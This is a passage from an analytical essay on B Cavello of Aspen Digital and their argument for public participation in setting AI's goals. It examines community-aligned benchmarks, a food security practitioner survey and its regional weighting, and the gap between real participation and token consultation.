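# B Cavello on public participation and inclusion in AI governance

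## B Cavello's work and where they make the argument

B Cavello is Director of Emerging Technologies at Aspen Digital, a program of the Aspen Institute, a nonprofit policy organization in Washington, D.C. Cavello, who uses they/them pronouns, argues that the public, especially the communities AI affects, should help decide what developers build AI to do. Cavello focuses on the choice of which problem a system should solve, which comes before the questions about harm that occupy much of AI governance, such as how to test a system, what to disclose about it, and who is liable when it goes wrong.

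Cavello explained the approach in an interview, Aspen Digital's *Reboot* (March 2026). They said they would love it if AI vastly improved the world, as many people claim it will. Their team takes that claim at face value and asks how to help the people who want a better world "focus on the problems that matter most". For food security, the team put the question to experts and practitioners in the field.

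### Participation, consultation and benchmarks

Public participation means that people outside government and industry take part in a decision and have some power to change its outcome. Consultation is weaker because an official or a company asks people for their views but keeps the decision. It can still be worth doing if those views affect the decision. Otherwise, it is token consultation. Suppose a city signs a contract for software that ranks applicants for public housing, and then holds a hearing about it. Residents have participated if they can stop or rewrite the contract, but the hearing is token if they can only comment on it, no matter how many attend.

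The applicants in that example are an affected community, meaning a group whose work, rights or welfare an AI system changes, whether or not its members use the system. Most of them will never see the software. A practitioner works professionally on a problem. In food security (reliable access to enough safe and nutritious food), practitioners include food bank managers and crop scientists. Practitioners may belong to the affected community, but many do not, so consulting them does not replace consulting people who go hungry.

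Cavello's team works partly through benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers measure and compare AI models. A benchmark combines a set of data with a scoring rule, for example a few thousand exam questions scored by the share that a model answers correctly. Developers compete on these scores, so the choice of test influences what they try to improve. Aspen Digital uses the term "community-aligned benchmark" for a test whose target comes from needs that a community or its practitioners have stated. One widely known list of such large needs is the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), 17 goals for 2030 that United Nations member states adopted in 2015, including Zero Hunger (Goal 2).

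### From card games to the Senate

Cavello has an economics degree from the University of Texas at Dallas, according to *B Cavello*, a biography on the website of their employer, the Aspen Institute. Before moving into policy, they co-led Phenomenon Media, an arts and education nonprofit, where they worked on a tool for teaching code without computers. They also directed product development and community at Exploding Kittens, a card game startup that broke crowdfunding records. They then joined IBM Watson, IBM's AI business, as Senior Engagement Lead, and led conversations with world leaders about AI strategy. IBM named them an LGBT+ "Out Role Model" for their work on diversity and inclusion inside and outside the company.

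In 2019 Cavello was a fellow of Assembly, a program on the ethics and governance of AI at MIT and Harvard. Cavello was also a research program lead at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, civil society and academics, where they worked on fairness, transparency and AI's effects on labor. The labor research dealt with people who often have no say over the systems that change their jobs.

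Cavello then moved to Congress through the Congressional Innovation Fellowship, which places technologists in legislative offices. A post titled "Serving as a Congressional Innovation Fellow" is dated April 21, 2021. Cavello advised Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, on privacy, internet governance and algorithmic accountability. Wyden's best-known bill on algorithmic accountability would require companies to assess the impacts of the AI systems they use and sell, according to his office's summary, *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023*. Cavello still mentors incoming fellows.

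Besides working at Aspen Digital, Cavello sits on the board of Metagov, a research nonprofit that promotes digital self-governance, in which online communities make and run their own rules. Seth Frey, a research director there, uses such communities as models for studying how institutions emerge, according to the speaker list of Funding the Commons, a conference where Cavello also spoke. Siegel Family Endowment's *B Cavello* lists them as a 2025–2026 fellow. Cavello was also assistant program chair for the 2025 NeurIPS conference, a major machine learning conference where many new benchmarks first appear.

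These biographies come largely from organizations that employ or support Cavello, and they are better evidence of the posts Cavello held than of what changed as a result. They indicate that Cavello has worked mostly inside institutions that already have a say in AI governance: a large technology company, a multi-stakeholder body, the Senate, and a policy institute. That experience is useful for anyone trying to open those institutions to wider participation, but it does not make Cavello a delegate of any affected community. The claim that such communities should have power still needs evidence from the communities themselves.

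### AI-ready publics and public-ready AI

The biographies give Cavello's aim as "empowering everyone to participate in technological and social governance". The phrase appears both on the Siegel page and in Tech Policy Press' *B Cavello*, so it is probably Cavello's own description of the work. The aim is broad, because "governance" covers any way of making and enforcing shared decisions, from a statute to the rules of an online forum.

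A narrower version followed in January 2025. Cavello (2025), in *AI Futures Worth Building*, looked back on the team's previous year, set out its plans, and described the work as cultivating "AI-ready publics and public-ready AI". AI-ready publics are people equipped to take part in decisions about the technology. Public-ready AI means systems built for what the public wants from them. Two projects came under each heading:

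- For AI-ready publics, Rising Civic AI Leaders helps technologists who are new to state and city government find their way around policy, work with civil society and meet peers and mentors. Defining Technologies of Our Time collects legal definitions of emerging technologies, with expert analysis, for policymakers who are drafting laws.
- For public-ready AI, Community-Aligned AI Benchmarks builds technical and policy mechanisms that reward developers for working on what the public wants. Amplify Public AI coordinates builders and advocates of public AI, meaning AI infrastructure that is publicly accessible, publicly accountable and sustained as a public good.

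Both projects for AI-ready publics serve a fairly small group, people who work in government or write its laws. There is a case for starting with them, since a city's technologists may advise on the systems its residents live with, and a legal definition can settle which companies a law covers. Aspen Digital has since turned the definitions project into a handbook and held a panel for congressional staff on how to define AI. But a tenant or a farmworker benefits only indirectly, if the officials do their jobs well. The Emerging Tech Primers come closer to the ambition of reaching "everyone". Aspen Digital's *Public Interest Technology* describes them as plain definitions for people "left out of emerging tech" who want to join in its debate, design and use.

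Public-ready AI has a different gap, which is that a company could use good market research to find out what people want and build it without giving them any power over the decision. Even if the product were excellent, nobody would have participated by the definition above. People can also learn a great deal about AI and have no open decision to use that knowledge in. Participation needs informed people, developers with a reason to listen, and some way for the public to hold the decision-maker accountable for the answer. The 2025 plan is strong on knowledge and incentives, but only one of its four projects, Amplify Public AI, includes accountability in its description.

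The plan is also deliberately hopeful. Cavello wrote that the team helps people "flex their hope muscles" by convening networks and producing resources that make it easier for technology to work for everyone. People who think they have no say over AI have little reason to attend a meeting about it, though hope is a weaker answer to someone who wants a particular system stopped.

### Posts and talks

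Cavello's personal writing predates the Aspen Digital program. Cavello's list of *Posts* runs from November 2017 to April 2025 and covers AI policy, drawing games, career advice, and small grants for women and for Pride projects. "Before we have the technology" dates from January 10, 2019, and "Fortunately, foresight" from August 29, 2022. Cavello published two posts on algorithmic accountability in August and September 2023, then began a five-part series, "How to get into AI policy", in January 2024 and finished it a year later.

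Cavello presented "Surveillance State of the Union" at Assembly in 2019, "Making AI Trustworthy and Transparent" at an IBM conference in 2020, and "The (Digital) Elephant in the Room" at the NATO Youth Summit in 2024. The summit, themed "Shaping Your Tomorrow", brought over 500 young adults from member and partner countries to Stockholm and Miami that May, with thousands more online, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Shaping Tomorrow Together* (2024).

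In 2025 Cavello repeatedly used the phrase "futures worth building". In the January plan it appeared as "AI futures worth building", and for the team's work it meant choosing what to build and widening the group that chooses. Cavello also used "Futures Worth Building" for a talk at Funding the Commons in San Francisco, where the program ranged from biodiversity data to decentralized AI and ways of paying for open-source software. On April 9 they published a post titled "Futures Worth Building, Futures Worth Fighting For".

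In their post on the end of USAID, the former US foreign aid agency, Cavello argues from national interest rather than from what the public is owed, as they do elsewhere. The post's summary on the Aspen Institute's site describes international development as "an investment in soft power" at a time of AI competition with China. An official who cares little about participation might accept that argument. But it is a fragile basis for inclusion, because a government that funds a community's priorities to gain influence can drop them when the influence no longer seems worth the money.

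Cavello's newest essay, "It's not the speed, it's the direction", replies to AI leaders' calls for a slowdown. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies in September 2026 to slow their rollout of increasingly powerful tools, and that other company leaders backed a slowdown. The essay's opening lines, which appear on Aspen Digital's profile page *B Cavello*, date the leaders' calls for "pacing" to the previous month, so the essay dates from about October.

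The title fits the priority in the 2025 plan, whose main question is what AI is for. In practice, the direction and speed of AI development are hard to separate. Surveying affected people takes months, and so does building a new benchmark. A developer that releases models faster than that will have released another one before the results arrive, so anyone who wants the public to influence direction has some reason to care about speed too.

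### Who wrote what

Much of the argument appears under Aspen Digital's name, so readers looking for Cavello's own view have to check the bylines. Cavello signed the January 2025 plan but wrote it as "we", meaning the team. The personal posts are theirs alone. The 2026 interview gives their spoken answers, edited for length and clarity.

The Aspen Institute also credits Cavello as an author of five other works: *Benchmarks 101*, *Intelligence in the Public Interest*, *Two Years of Public AI*, *Reimagining AI in the Wake of USAID* and *Making the Most of the Global Digital Compact*, about a UN agreement on digital technology. The summary of the UN piece uses "I" and refers to remarks Cavello made at a UN stakeholder consultation. *Two Years of Public AI* uses "we" and describes a shared project. These credits do not rule out co-authors, so it is fair to hold Cavello to the arguments in these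 works but risky to assume they wrote every sentence.

*Feeding the Future*, which presents the team's global survey of food practitioners, is not on that list. Cavello has general responsibility for the project because they direct the emerging technologies work and discussed the survey's findings in the interview, but the findings are Aspen Digital's.

The wording on the unsigned program pages, such as *Public Interest Technology* and Aspen Digital's *Responsible Innovation*, is close to Cavello's but differs in at least one important way. In 2025, Cavello wrote of AI that focuses on "what the public actually wants". On the unsigned pages, the same benchmark project is about tests that "reflect and encode public values". People's wants and values can differ. Someone may want cheap grocery delivery and also believe that couriers deserve decent pay, and a benchmark that measured only the first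 could give a top score to a system that cut the couriers' wages.

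## Why the public should help set AI's goals, and who is left out

The choice between encoding people's wants and encoding their values in a benchmark matters only if developers care about benchmarks. Aspen Digital argued that they do in *Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2025), a report for which the Aspen Institute credits Cavello as an author. The argument runs as follows:

- Benchmarks steer AI research, because high scores help researchers publish, win grants and build a reputation.
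- The benchmarks in common use do not measure progress on what the public most needs.
- Many developers would like to do some social good but do not know what those needs are.
- Most efforts to involve the public come after developers have built a model, when its goals are already set.
- The public should therefore help define the targets.

The premises of this argument are all factual claims, and they don't by themselves show that the public should participate. A panel of agronomists could write better targets without asking anyone else. The conclusion also requires either that affected people know something the experts don't, or that they have a right to a say whatever they know. Aspen Digital draws on the first idea when it says developers are "not versed in the needs and priorities of the public," and on the second when it says many people see AI as "being done to them, not with them."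 If knowledge were the only reason for participation, participation would be unnecessary once someone found an easier way to collect that knowledge.

### How a benchmark steers research

Researchers commonly improve a model by testing it, changing something, testing it again and keeping the changes that raise the score. People also take a high score on a well-known test as a sign of good research, which makes a paper easier to publish and a lab easier to fund. Work on a task that no popular test covers brings none of these rewards.

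Aspen Digital gives the example of MS COCO, a dataset for testing how well models recognize and locate objects in photographs and write captions. In *Reclaiming AI for Development*, Aspen Digital's companion report, the economist Francisco Jure adds ImageNet, a 2010 collection of millions of labeled images that prompted the development of many image recognition models. Jure, who thanks Cavello for support but is the report's only named author, calls benchmarks "both compass and currency".

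These cases make the claim plausible, but they don't show how large the effect is. Image recognition had obvious commercial uses, so many researchers might have worked on it anyway. In its background note *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence, Digitalization and Data Governance for Food Security and Nutrition* (2026), HLPE-FSN, the UN panel that assesses the science on food security, traces hallucinations (the confident falsehoods that language models produce) to the use of standardized benchmarks in training. A test that gives no credit for "I don't know" rewards guessing. If the panel is right, benchmarks also shape models in ways nobody wanted.

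The claim is weaker for companies than for universities. Academics care a great deal about papers and grants, but companies also answer to customers and investors, and people who cannot afford food have little to spend. Jure seems to recognize this problem, because he proposes funding to go with the benchmarks. Development banks could pay for documented improvements in nutrition or guarantee loans to projects that private investors consider too risky. That money might well attract companies to a hunger benchmark, which would otherwise offer them mostly prestige.

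### Who is left out

Over about six months, Aspen Digital interviewed a few dozen people who belong to or work with communities that AI is likely to affect. The team asked what each community might want from an AI system, and many were preoccupied with harm. A researcher who works with artists said that artists usually like new tools but feel sidelined because developers rarely build with artists' needs in mind. An educator described teachers' worries about their jobs and about how AI affects learning. A writer reported fears that the entertainment business would change permanently, since recommendation algorithms had already disrupted how the public engages with writers' work. An Indigenous activist worried about exploitation but also said language support was needed.

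The activist's answer shows how much a benchmark can miss. Developers could score a model on how well it translates into an indigenous language and still not know whether the company had taken the recordings without permission. The interviews show that such complaints exist but not how common they are, and some interviewees spoke about a group they work with but may not belong to.

According to Jure, communities in the Global South (broadly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) and marginalized groups in richer countries are "left out of the optimization loop", the cycle of testing and adjusting described above. Developers built most leading benchmarks from data that was plentiful and mainly in English. If no benchmark covers a task such as predicting crop resilience, he argues, developers have no incentive to work on it.

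In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the United Nations advisory body on AI noted that none of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large models was in a developing country. It also cited an analysis of grants, mostly from US foundations, for AI projects that address the Sustainable Development Goals. From 2018 to 2023, only 10 percent of those grants went to organizations based in low- or middle-income countries. Artigas and Manyika (2024), who co-chaired the advisory body, wrote that in a sample of major AI governance efforts outside the UN, seven countries had taken part in all of them, while 118, mainly in the Global South, had taken part in none.

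National averages don't show some of the people who are furthest from these decisions. HLPE-FSN reports that in low- and middle-income countries, rural people are 25 percent less likely than city dwellers to use mobile internet, and women are 14 percent less likely than men. People who are offline leave few digital records, so models trained on such records tend to work badly for them. The panel calls places without reliable data "data deserts" and notes that food security is often under threat there, as in the Sahel and the Horn of Africa. Benchmarks like the one Aspen Digital plans also need data, so they may be hardest to build for the places with the greatest need.

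### Four questions that led to food security

Aspen Digital chose the subject of the first benchmark project by comparing the SDGs rather than basing the choice on the interviews. It considered which goals the public prioritizes, which are furthest off track, where AI could be useful, and where existing AI work leaves gaps.

To gauge public priorities, the team relied mainly on Ipsos' *Global public ranks ending hunger and poverty and ensuring healthy lives* (2021), an online poll of 19,585 adults in 28 countries. Each person ranked, by priority, eight goals chosen at random from 16 of the 17. Zero Hunger came first overall and in 20 of the countries. In a separate survey, 366 sustainability experts from 66 countries also put hunger among the top priorities.

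The Ipsos result is solid evidence that people care about hunger, but the survey did not ask about AI. Someone can rank hunger first and still prefer that governments spend the money on school meals rather than AI. The sample also leaves out many of the people most at risk of hunger. In 12 of the countries, including India, Brazil and South Africa, Ipsos describes its respondents as more urban, educated or affluent than the general population. South Africa was the only sub-Saharan African country surveyed.

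Aspen Digital found from the UN's 2024 report on the Sustainable Development Goals that Zero Hunger was among the goals furthest behind schedule. About 733 million people, roughly one in eleven, faced hunger in 2023.

To judge where AI could help, the team used a survey paper that lists published evidence of AI enabling or inhibiting each part of each SDG. They gave a high "opportunity score" to goals that were off track and had evidence that AI could help. The main text of *Intelligence in the Public Interest* says almost half the goals scored high, while its summary says over half. A larger problem is that published evidence depends on what researchers have chosen to study, so a method meant to find neglected goals can miss a goal because researchers have neglected it. Gender Equality, for example, scored low partly because few publications showed AI helping with it.

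The report's best-known finding, from the last question, is that 3.6 percent of 13,592 projects in a database of AI work on the SDGs addressed Zero Hunger, compared with 36 percent for industry and infrastructure and about 25 percent for health. The Zero Hunger share was the same in Aspen Digital's *Feeding the Future* (2026), which covers June 2025 through January 2026.

That is about 490 projects. An equal split among 17 goals would give each goal about 6 percent, or somewhat more because some projects count toward several goals. Hunger therefore gets less than an even share, though still many projects. A project count also gives a student prototype the same weight as a national famine warning system, and it doesn't measure money or effect. Because it counts projects rather than benchmarks, it supports the claim about misdirected benchmarks only indirectly.

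For a project about public involvement, the public had a fairly small part in choosing hunger as the first problem to work on. People ranked a list of goals that governments had agreed on, and the team then chose hunger using the poll results and its own analysis. No benchmark addressed the concerns of the worried teacher or the sidelined artist from the interviews. Starting with one problem is reasonable for a small team, and Aspen Digital planned to bring in food security experts and community representatives at the next stage, when it would design the targets.

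### The UN survey behind the 42 percent

Aspen Digital's *Intelligence in the Public Interest* contains a figure that needs correcting. It reports that 42 percent of experts from lower- and lower-middle-income countries said AI would never have an impact on the SDGs, but the published survey does not support that wording.

The United Nations technology envoy's office ran the survey from August 9 to 21, 2024. It invited over 1,000 people, largely through its own and the advisory body's networks, and about 120 experts from 38 countries replied. Nearly half were nationals of the UN's Western group of countries. The office asked when AI would be at least 50 percent likely to have a *major* positive impact on the SDGs. When asked about poorer countries, 42 percent chose "Longer than 10 years / never". That group could include people who expected a major impact in 2036 and people who expected only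 modest benefits.

The 42 percent is a share of 65 respondents who had reported relevant knowledge of poorer countries but did not necessarily come from them. Of the 78 people in the survey who reported that knowledge, 27 were nationals of the Western group. The other 58 percent of the 65 expected a major impact within ten years, which is much more hopeful than Aspen Digital's version.

Only 21 percent of the experts asked about poorer countries expected AI to have a major impact there within three years, compared with 46 percent of those asked about richer countries. The experts rated AI's likely contribution to Zero Hunger in poorer countries over the next three years at an average of 1.67 on a scale from 1 (no positive impact) to 5 (transformative), and half of them expected no positive impact.

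The experts made these forecasts before the large gains in AI capability of 2025 and 2026, and some would surely give earlier dates today. But when the United Nations asked them what made AI harder to use in poorer countries, they rated weak infrastructure and lack of computing power highest. More capable models and better benchmarks do not bring electricity to a village, so the survey is stronger evidence of a gap between countries than of a gap that benchmarks can close.

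### What developers know, and when the public comes in

Developers know about broad problems such as hunger without polling the public, but they are much less likely to know the details. In the March 2026 interview on Aspen Digital's site, Cavello said of world hunger that "everyone has known it's a problem basically since the dawn of humanity". But an engineer may not know whether a particular region loses more food in storage or on the road. The United Nations advisory body supports the point about details, writing that AI experts who lack full knowledge of a field often design solutions that work on a computer but fall short in actual development settings.

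Sometimes the problem is incentives, though, rather than a lack of knowledge. HLPE-FSN describes Plantix, a farm advice app whose makers originally said they wanted to reduce pesticide use but later started selling pesticides to satisfy their investors. Talking to more farmers probably would not have prevented that. On its page for the benchmark project, Aspen Digital also treats incentives as the root problem, and observes that "AI for good" hackathons regularly fail to produce lasting results. The team therefore wants to change what earns a high score as well as supply information. In a case like Plantix, this would work only if the score mattered more to the company than satisfying its investors.

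Aspen Digital says public input tends to come late, for example in red-teaming, where testers try to make a system misbehave. By then the developer has already decided what the system is for. The team gives no count of these efforts, but its description is plausible, and few people outside the field get to comment on a research agenda.

Late input has advantages too, because people can react to a real system and a city can refuse to buy it. Early on, they have to imagine a product that does not exist, and the developer may change course before it is built. Aspen Digital presents its work as a complement to later evaluation, which seems right, since a community that helped choose the goal would still want a way to object to the result.

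### Whether better general-purpose AI would be enough

A skeptic could accept all this and still see no need for a hunger benchmark. General-purpose models keep getting better at science, languages and planning, and those skills may help crop breeders and aid agencies even if no one tests the models on hunger.

So far, evidence from food systems favors narrower tools. HLPE-FSN found that most proven advances came from specific-purpose AI, such as a model that predicts spoilage. General-purpose systems helped explain results to non-specialists, but they were rarely deployed in high-stakes food work and their benefits were less consistent. The panel also cites a forthcoming review of a decade of agricultural AI research by INRAE, France's agricultural research institute, which found that the most effective projects started from a clearly stated problem. This supports Cavello's priority of choosing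 the problem before the tool.

The panel aimed to assess what organizations had already deployed, and deployment and evaluation lag well behind the newest models. Its findings are therefore weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 could do, but better evidence of obstacles that remain when models improve. For example, a model built for the Horn of Africa completely failed to predict the famine in Tigray that followed the outbreak of war in November 2020. Signals had appeared in conflict data three months before official classifications showed the crisis. In a 2025 review of machine-learning forecasts of acute food insecurity, only four studies used conflict data. Researchers had built models around drought because satellites record it well.

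Tigray is a good argument for asking people who work in a region what causes hunger there. It is also a reason to be careful with benchmarks, because one made up mostly of past droughts could have given the same model a high score.

Aspen Digital's *Feeding the Future* offers a reply to the skeptic. It argues that discussions of AI for good usually start from the tools and ask where to apply them, when they should ask "what capabilities are needed?" The team therefore deliberately kept AI out of its survey of food practitioners, so that ideas about what is easy or currently possible would not influence the answers. The same reasoning partly justifies using the Ipsos poll, since the aim was to ask about goals without mentioning AI. But at some stage people have to say whether they want AI involved, and the poll does not show whether they do.

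The team could add that a hunger benchmark need not favor specialized models. Developers could also run it on general-purpose models, and without a test like this nobody would know whether general progress in AI was helping with hunger. This seems a better argument than the claim that AI won't help with hunger unless someone builds a benchmark for it, because it holds even if general-purpose models turn out to be very good at the task.

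HLPE-FSN mentions a similar effort by the Institute for Agriculture and Artificial Intelligence, launched in late 2025, which is developing benchmarks for farming tasks. But farming is only part of the problem. The practitioners in Aspen Digital's survey gave high priority to governance, such as who controls land, and governance is much harder to turn into a dataset and a scoring rule.

### Teaching to the test

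Developers may learn to game any benchmark they care about. In Aspen Digital's companion report, Jure draws this warning from international development, where funders have relied on numerical targets for decades. Many countries raised school enrollment to meet global education goals, but many children learned little. Even before COVID-19, most 10-year-olds in low- and middle-income countries could not understand a simple text, and the share who cannot is now close to 70 percent.

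Jure proposes clusters of benchmarks as a remedy. A food security cluster might combine tests of agricultural productivity, supply chains, climate resilience and nutrition. This would be harder to game, because a developer could not score well by raising crop yields alone. But someone would have to decide how much each test counts, and a farmer, a trader and a mother of small children might weigh them differently. If the public is to help set the targets, it should also help decide these weights.

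Even a well-weighted cluster of benchmarks can't show whether fewer people are hungry, because it only measures models. HLPE-FSN advises judging digital tools by their final effect on food security and nutrition, and writes that public institutions will have to assess that effect beyond any technical benchmark. Aspen Digital accepts that benchmarks are imperfect and don't suit some problems, and it leaves the study of finished systems to other organizations. Those organizations would have to report back to whoever maintains the benchmark, because a model's score can improve for years without improving what anyone eats.

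## What separates participation from token consultation

If the public is to help choose benchmark targets, there has to be some way to tell whether its answers made a difference. The work of Cavello's team implies four conditions for this. The list is a reconstruction from the team's reports and project pages, not one that Cavello has stated:

- Organizers ask people before anyone has fixed the goals.
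- They ask what people need, not where a given tool might fit.
- The answers determine the next step.
- Someone translates the needs into terms that developers use.

The team argues for the first two in *Intelligence in the Public Interest* and *Feeding the Future*. The benchmark project's stated purpose is translation. Aspen Digital says the project is meant to help communities "better articulate their needs and aspirations" to the people who build technology.

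The condition that people's answers affect the decision has less support. When Aspen Digital invited responses to its survey in 2025, it said the results would "help guide" new benchmarks, but it did not promise to follow them. Yet this condition is the most important difference between participation and token consultation. Without it, a hospital could ask its nurses early on what they need, translate their answers perfectly into engineering language, and still buy the software it had already chosen.

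### Stricter tests

In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US housing department on citizen participation, arranged the ways officials involve residents on eight rungs, according to how much power the residents gain. She did not count the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, as participation. She called the next three tokenism: informing, consultation and placation. Only the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, give residents real power over the outcome.

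Arnstein put attitude surveys on the consultation rung. Officials sometimes act on surveys, but respondents have no assurance that they will. By her standard, a project could meet all four conditions above and still be tokenism, because an organizer that follows the answers out of goodwill can stop at any time.

But her ladder fits a neighborhood plan better than a benchmark. A city council can give residents a veto over a demolition because the decision belongs to the council. Aspen Digital does not decide what Google or Meta trains its models to do, so even if it gave farmers complete control over a benchmark, developers could decline to use it. So anyone judging the project has to check both who sets the target and whether developers pursue it.

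In 2020 Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of "participation-washing" in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. An organization does this when it points to the people it involved to make a project look fair, even if their involvement changed little or mainly benefited the organization. The paper also describes much participation in AI, such as labeling data, as work that often goes unrecognized. The Partnership on AI, Cavello's former employer, made a similar point in 2022 in its principles for engaging the public, which begin with the idea that participation is labor and that organizers should recognize it.

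None of the four conditions covers participants' labor. An organizer could ask early, listen closely and act on every answer without paying or crediting the people who answered.

### What the team asked food practitioners

*Feeding the Future* is the best test of these conditions so far. Its acknowledgments name Francisco Jure, Eleanor Tursman and Cavello as its producers. Before the survey, the team held interviews, workshops and a webinar with more than 35 practitioners and researchers. The team used the workshops and its own reading to list six challenges, from low crop yields to weak public institutions.

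The survey ran from July to September 2025 in English, Spanish, French and Chinese, and 115 people ranked the six challenges by importance. Respondents were instructed to ignore whether a problem was currently solvable and "how much current technology can help" (Aspen Digital, *Annex B*, 2026).

Each question in the next part of the survey named a challenge and showed four strategies drawn at random from a list of 53. Respondents picked the one they thought would help most. They answered five questions about the challenge they had ranked first and five about another. 103 people started this part, and the team dropped five for answering too fast to have thought about the questions.

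"Promote inclusive land governance through participatory policy and legal processes" came first. Land governance means the rules and institutions that decide who may own, use and inherit land. Making the government's food administration more transparent and accountable came second, followed by savings and small loans for cooperatives and other underserved groups.

Asking about needs first changed which uses of technology looked important, but it didn't rule technology out. A team that had started from AI tools would probably have chosen differently. Spotting crop disease is an obvious job for image recognition, but early detection and treatment of plant diseases finished 45th in the full list, Aspen Digital's *Annex C* (2026). Other tasks that suit AI ranked higher, with forecasting and planning tools for small farmers seventh and better early warning of pests, droughts and extreme weather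 eleventh.

In a March 2026 interview on the Reboot Democracy blog, *Q&A on AI, Food Security, and the Case for Institutional Reform*, Cavello told Banin (2026) that the survey of practitioners was meant to find where "energy, investment, and innovation" would have the greatest impact. Cavello also described the team's wider work as asking how people can "shape the technologies" to build the future they want. In the survey, practitioners had the smaller role of supplying priorities, and the shaping was left to a later group.

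According to the interview's introduction, the main finding was that practitioners emphasized institutional capacity, governance and "distributional challenges". The first two fit the survey well, since they ranked first or second in every group of respondents. The third fits only if it refers to who gets a fair share, because respondents working in poorer regions ranked access and distribution, meaning physically getting food to people, last of the six challenges.

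### How the weighting works

Too many respondents worked in North America. To correct for this, the team sorted the world's regions into three clusters by their average score on the UN's Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. It then gave more weight to answers from clusters with more food-insecure people. The figures below come from Aspen Digital's *Annex A* (2026) and the main report. Some respondents worked in several regions and count in more than one cluster.

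| Where respondents work | Respondents | Food-insecure people (millions) | Weight | Rank of land governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less Developed Regions | 24 | 1,676.8 | 16.13 | 1st |
| More Developed Regions | 32 | 512 | 6.57 | 7th |
| Most Developed Regions | 42 | 99 | 1.67 | 6th |
| No region named | 40 | 206.75 (estimate) | 3.32 | Below 10th |

Each weight is the cluster's share of the table's food-insecure people multiplied by the cluster's number of respondents. For Less Developed Regions, 67.2 percent times 24 gives 16.13, so one respondent there counted about 17 times as much as one in the Most Developed Regions.

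To score a strategy, the team multiplied three numbers: how often respondents in a cluster chose it when it appeared, how important those respondents considered the challenge in question, and the regional weight. It then added up the results for all challenges and clusters. Importance came from respondents' rankings, with first place counting as 1, second place as 1/2, and so on down to 1/6.

Weighting was sensible because without it, a survey about world hunger would have mostly reflected the views of people who work in rich countries. But it corrects only part of the imbalance, because a cluster with more respondents still gets more weight. Less Developed Regions have about 73 percent of the food-insecure people in the three clusters but only 58 percent of the total weight. That 58 percent comes from at most 24 people, and giving their answers more weight doesn't make them more typical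 of the people who work in Africa and South Asia. Land governance came first only in this cluster, so its first place overall depends heavily on their answers.

The 40 respondents who named no region are also a problem. The team assumed that they were spread across the three clusters in the same proportions as everyone else, but their answers suggest otherwise. Like respondents in the Most Developed Regions, they put governance first and ranked farm production low. Their favorite strategy, using mandates or other regulation to get large food retailers to stock more fresh food, finished 46th overall. If most of them do work in rich countries, they are weighted too heavily.

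### How much the ranking can support

Respondents seem to have found the five lowest-ranked strategies less useful. These five appeared more than 380 times between them, and Aspen Digital reports that respondents chose them fewer than 50 times, or less than about 13 percent. With four options per question, respondents would choose an average strategy about 25 percent of the time, so any five strategies picked in advance would get about 95 choices by chance. The evidence is weaker than a comparison of 13 with 25 percent suggests, because these five were picked for ranking lowest, and some strategies in a list of 53 will rank low by luck. Even so, luck alone would probably have left the worst five with around 60 choices.

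The order at the top is much less certain. Land governance (0.5630) and government transparency (0.5615) practically tied. If 98 people each answered ten questions with four options, each strategy appeared about 74 times, or about three times for each combination of the six challenges and four respondent groups. The annexes give no margins of error. The survey is reasonable evidence that governance and finance for small producers belong near the top, but it can't show that land governance belongs above transparency.

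The strategies also differ in how attractive they sound. Respondents were told to answer "quickly and instinctively", and few people in this field would object to anything "inclusive" and "participatory". But wording can't be the whole explanation, because "transparency and accountability" in international food aid ranked 50th. The respondents' backgrounds may matter more. Of the 82 or so who described themselves, 49 reported expertise in policy and governance, and people with that training may be quicker to see hunger as a governance problem.

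### From the survey to the working group

In the January 2026 web version of the report, Aspen Digital merged the two top strategies into one priority covering government food administration and land governance. This was a fair reading because the scores were so close. A later PDF version names only land governance, and so does *AI for Food Security Working Group*, Aspen Digital's page for the experts who took over the next stage in 2026. Their focus for the year is AI capabilities that promote inclusive land governance.

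The answers therefore influenced the next step. A team that had already settled on crop yields would not have ended up with land law. But the survey only narrowed the options, and Aspen Digital made the final choice. There may have been good reasons to drop food administration, such as a small group's limited time, but neither the PDF nor the group's page explains the change.

The page lists 48 people, including Cavello, Tursman, Jure and the group's facilitator, Heila Precel. They come from universities, the World Bank, the United Nations, the Gates Foundation and various nonprofits. Several work directly on land issues, among them Alain Christian Essimi Biloa of the International Land Coalition. Diego Garcia-Olano works at Meta and Gabriel Tseng at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and both organizations build large AI models. Both men know what makes a benchmark usable,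 which helps with translation, but their participation doesn't commit their employers to anything. The page lists nobody as a farmer or as a delegate of a farmers' organization.

Aspen Digital's *AI for Food Security Working Group Nomination Form* sought food security experts and AI researchers with experience of benchmarks. Members were to contribute about ten hours between April and September 2026. Aspen Digital promised to name them publicly, and the form mentioned no payment. Public credit may be fair recognition for a salaried researcher, but it would be a poor offer to a farmer who loses a day's income to attend. The survey's respondents were anonymous, which protected them but meant the team could thank them only as a group.

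Ten hours is also not much time for a hard translation problem. A benchmark for land governance might test whether a model can explain inheritance law correctly in a local language or detect when a land registry omits a community's customary claim. Each task needs data, correct answers and someone with the standing to say what is correct. In a land dispute, people may disagree about who has that standing.

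Reboot Democracy describes UbuntuGuard, a benchmark that checks whether AI tools comply with local norms. It is built from policies that 155 African experts wrote, and covers ten languages and six countries. Compliance with a written policy is probably easier to score than progress toward inclusive land governance, but UbuntuGuard shows that local experts' knowledge can be turned into a benchmark.

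Aspen Digital's group has not visibly reached that step. In late November 2026, after the months set aside for the work had passed, Aspen Digital still wrote on the group's page that members' perspectives "will help develop" benchmarks. The page listed no target, no contest for developers and no company that had agreed to use the result. As one follow-up, Aspen Digital held a virtual roundtable in April on land governance in the United States, covering financing, access to information and models for cooperation. The United States was an odd place to start, because respondents working in much poorer regions had put land governance at the top of the ranking.

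Benchmarks take time, so the lack of an announcement after less than a year doesn't prove that the project has failed. But so far it has done better at meeting the conditions on timing and needs than those on answers and translation. Its timing is still open to criticism, because the team had decided to produce an AI benchmark before it surveyed anyone. The survey questions also left out technology, so respondents never got to say whether they wanted AI involved in land governance at all.

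### Practitioners and people chosen by lot

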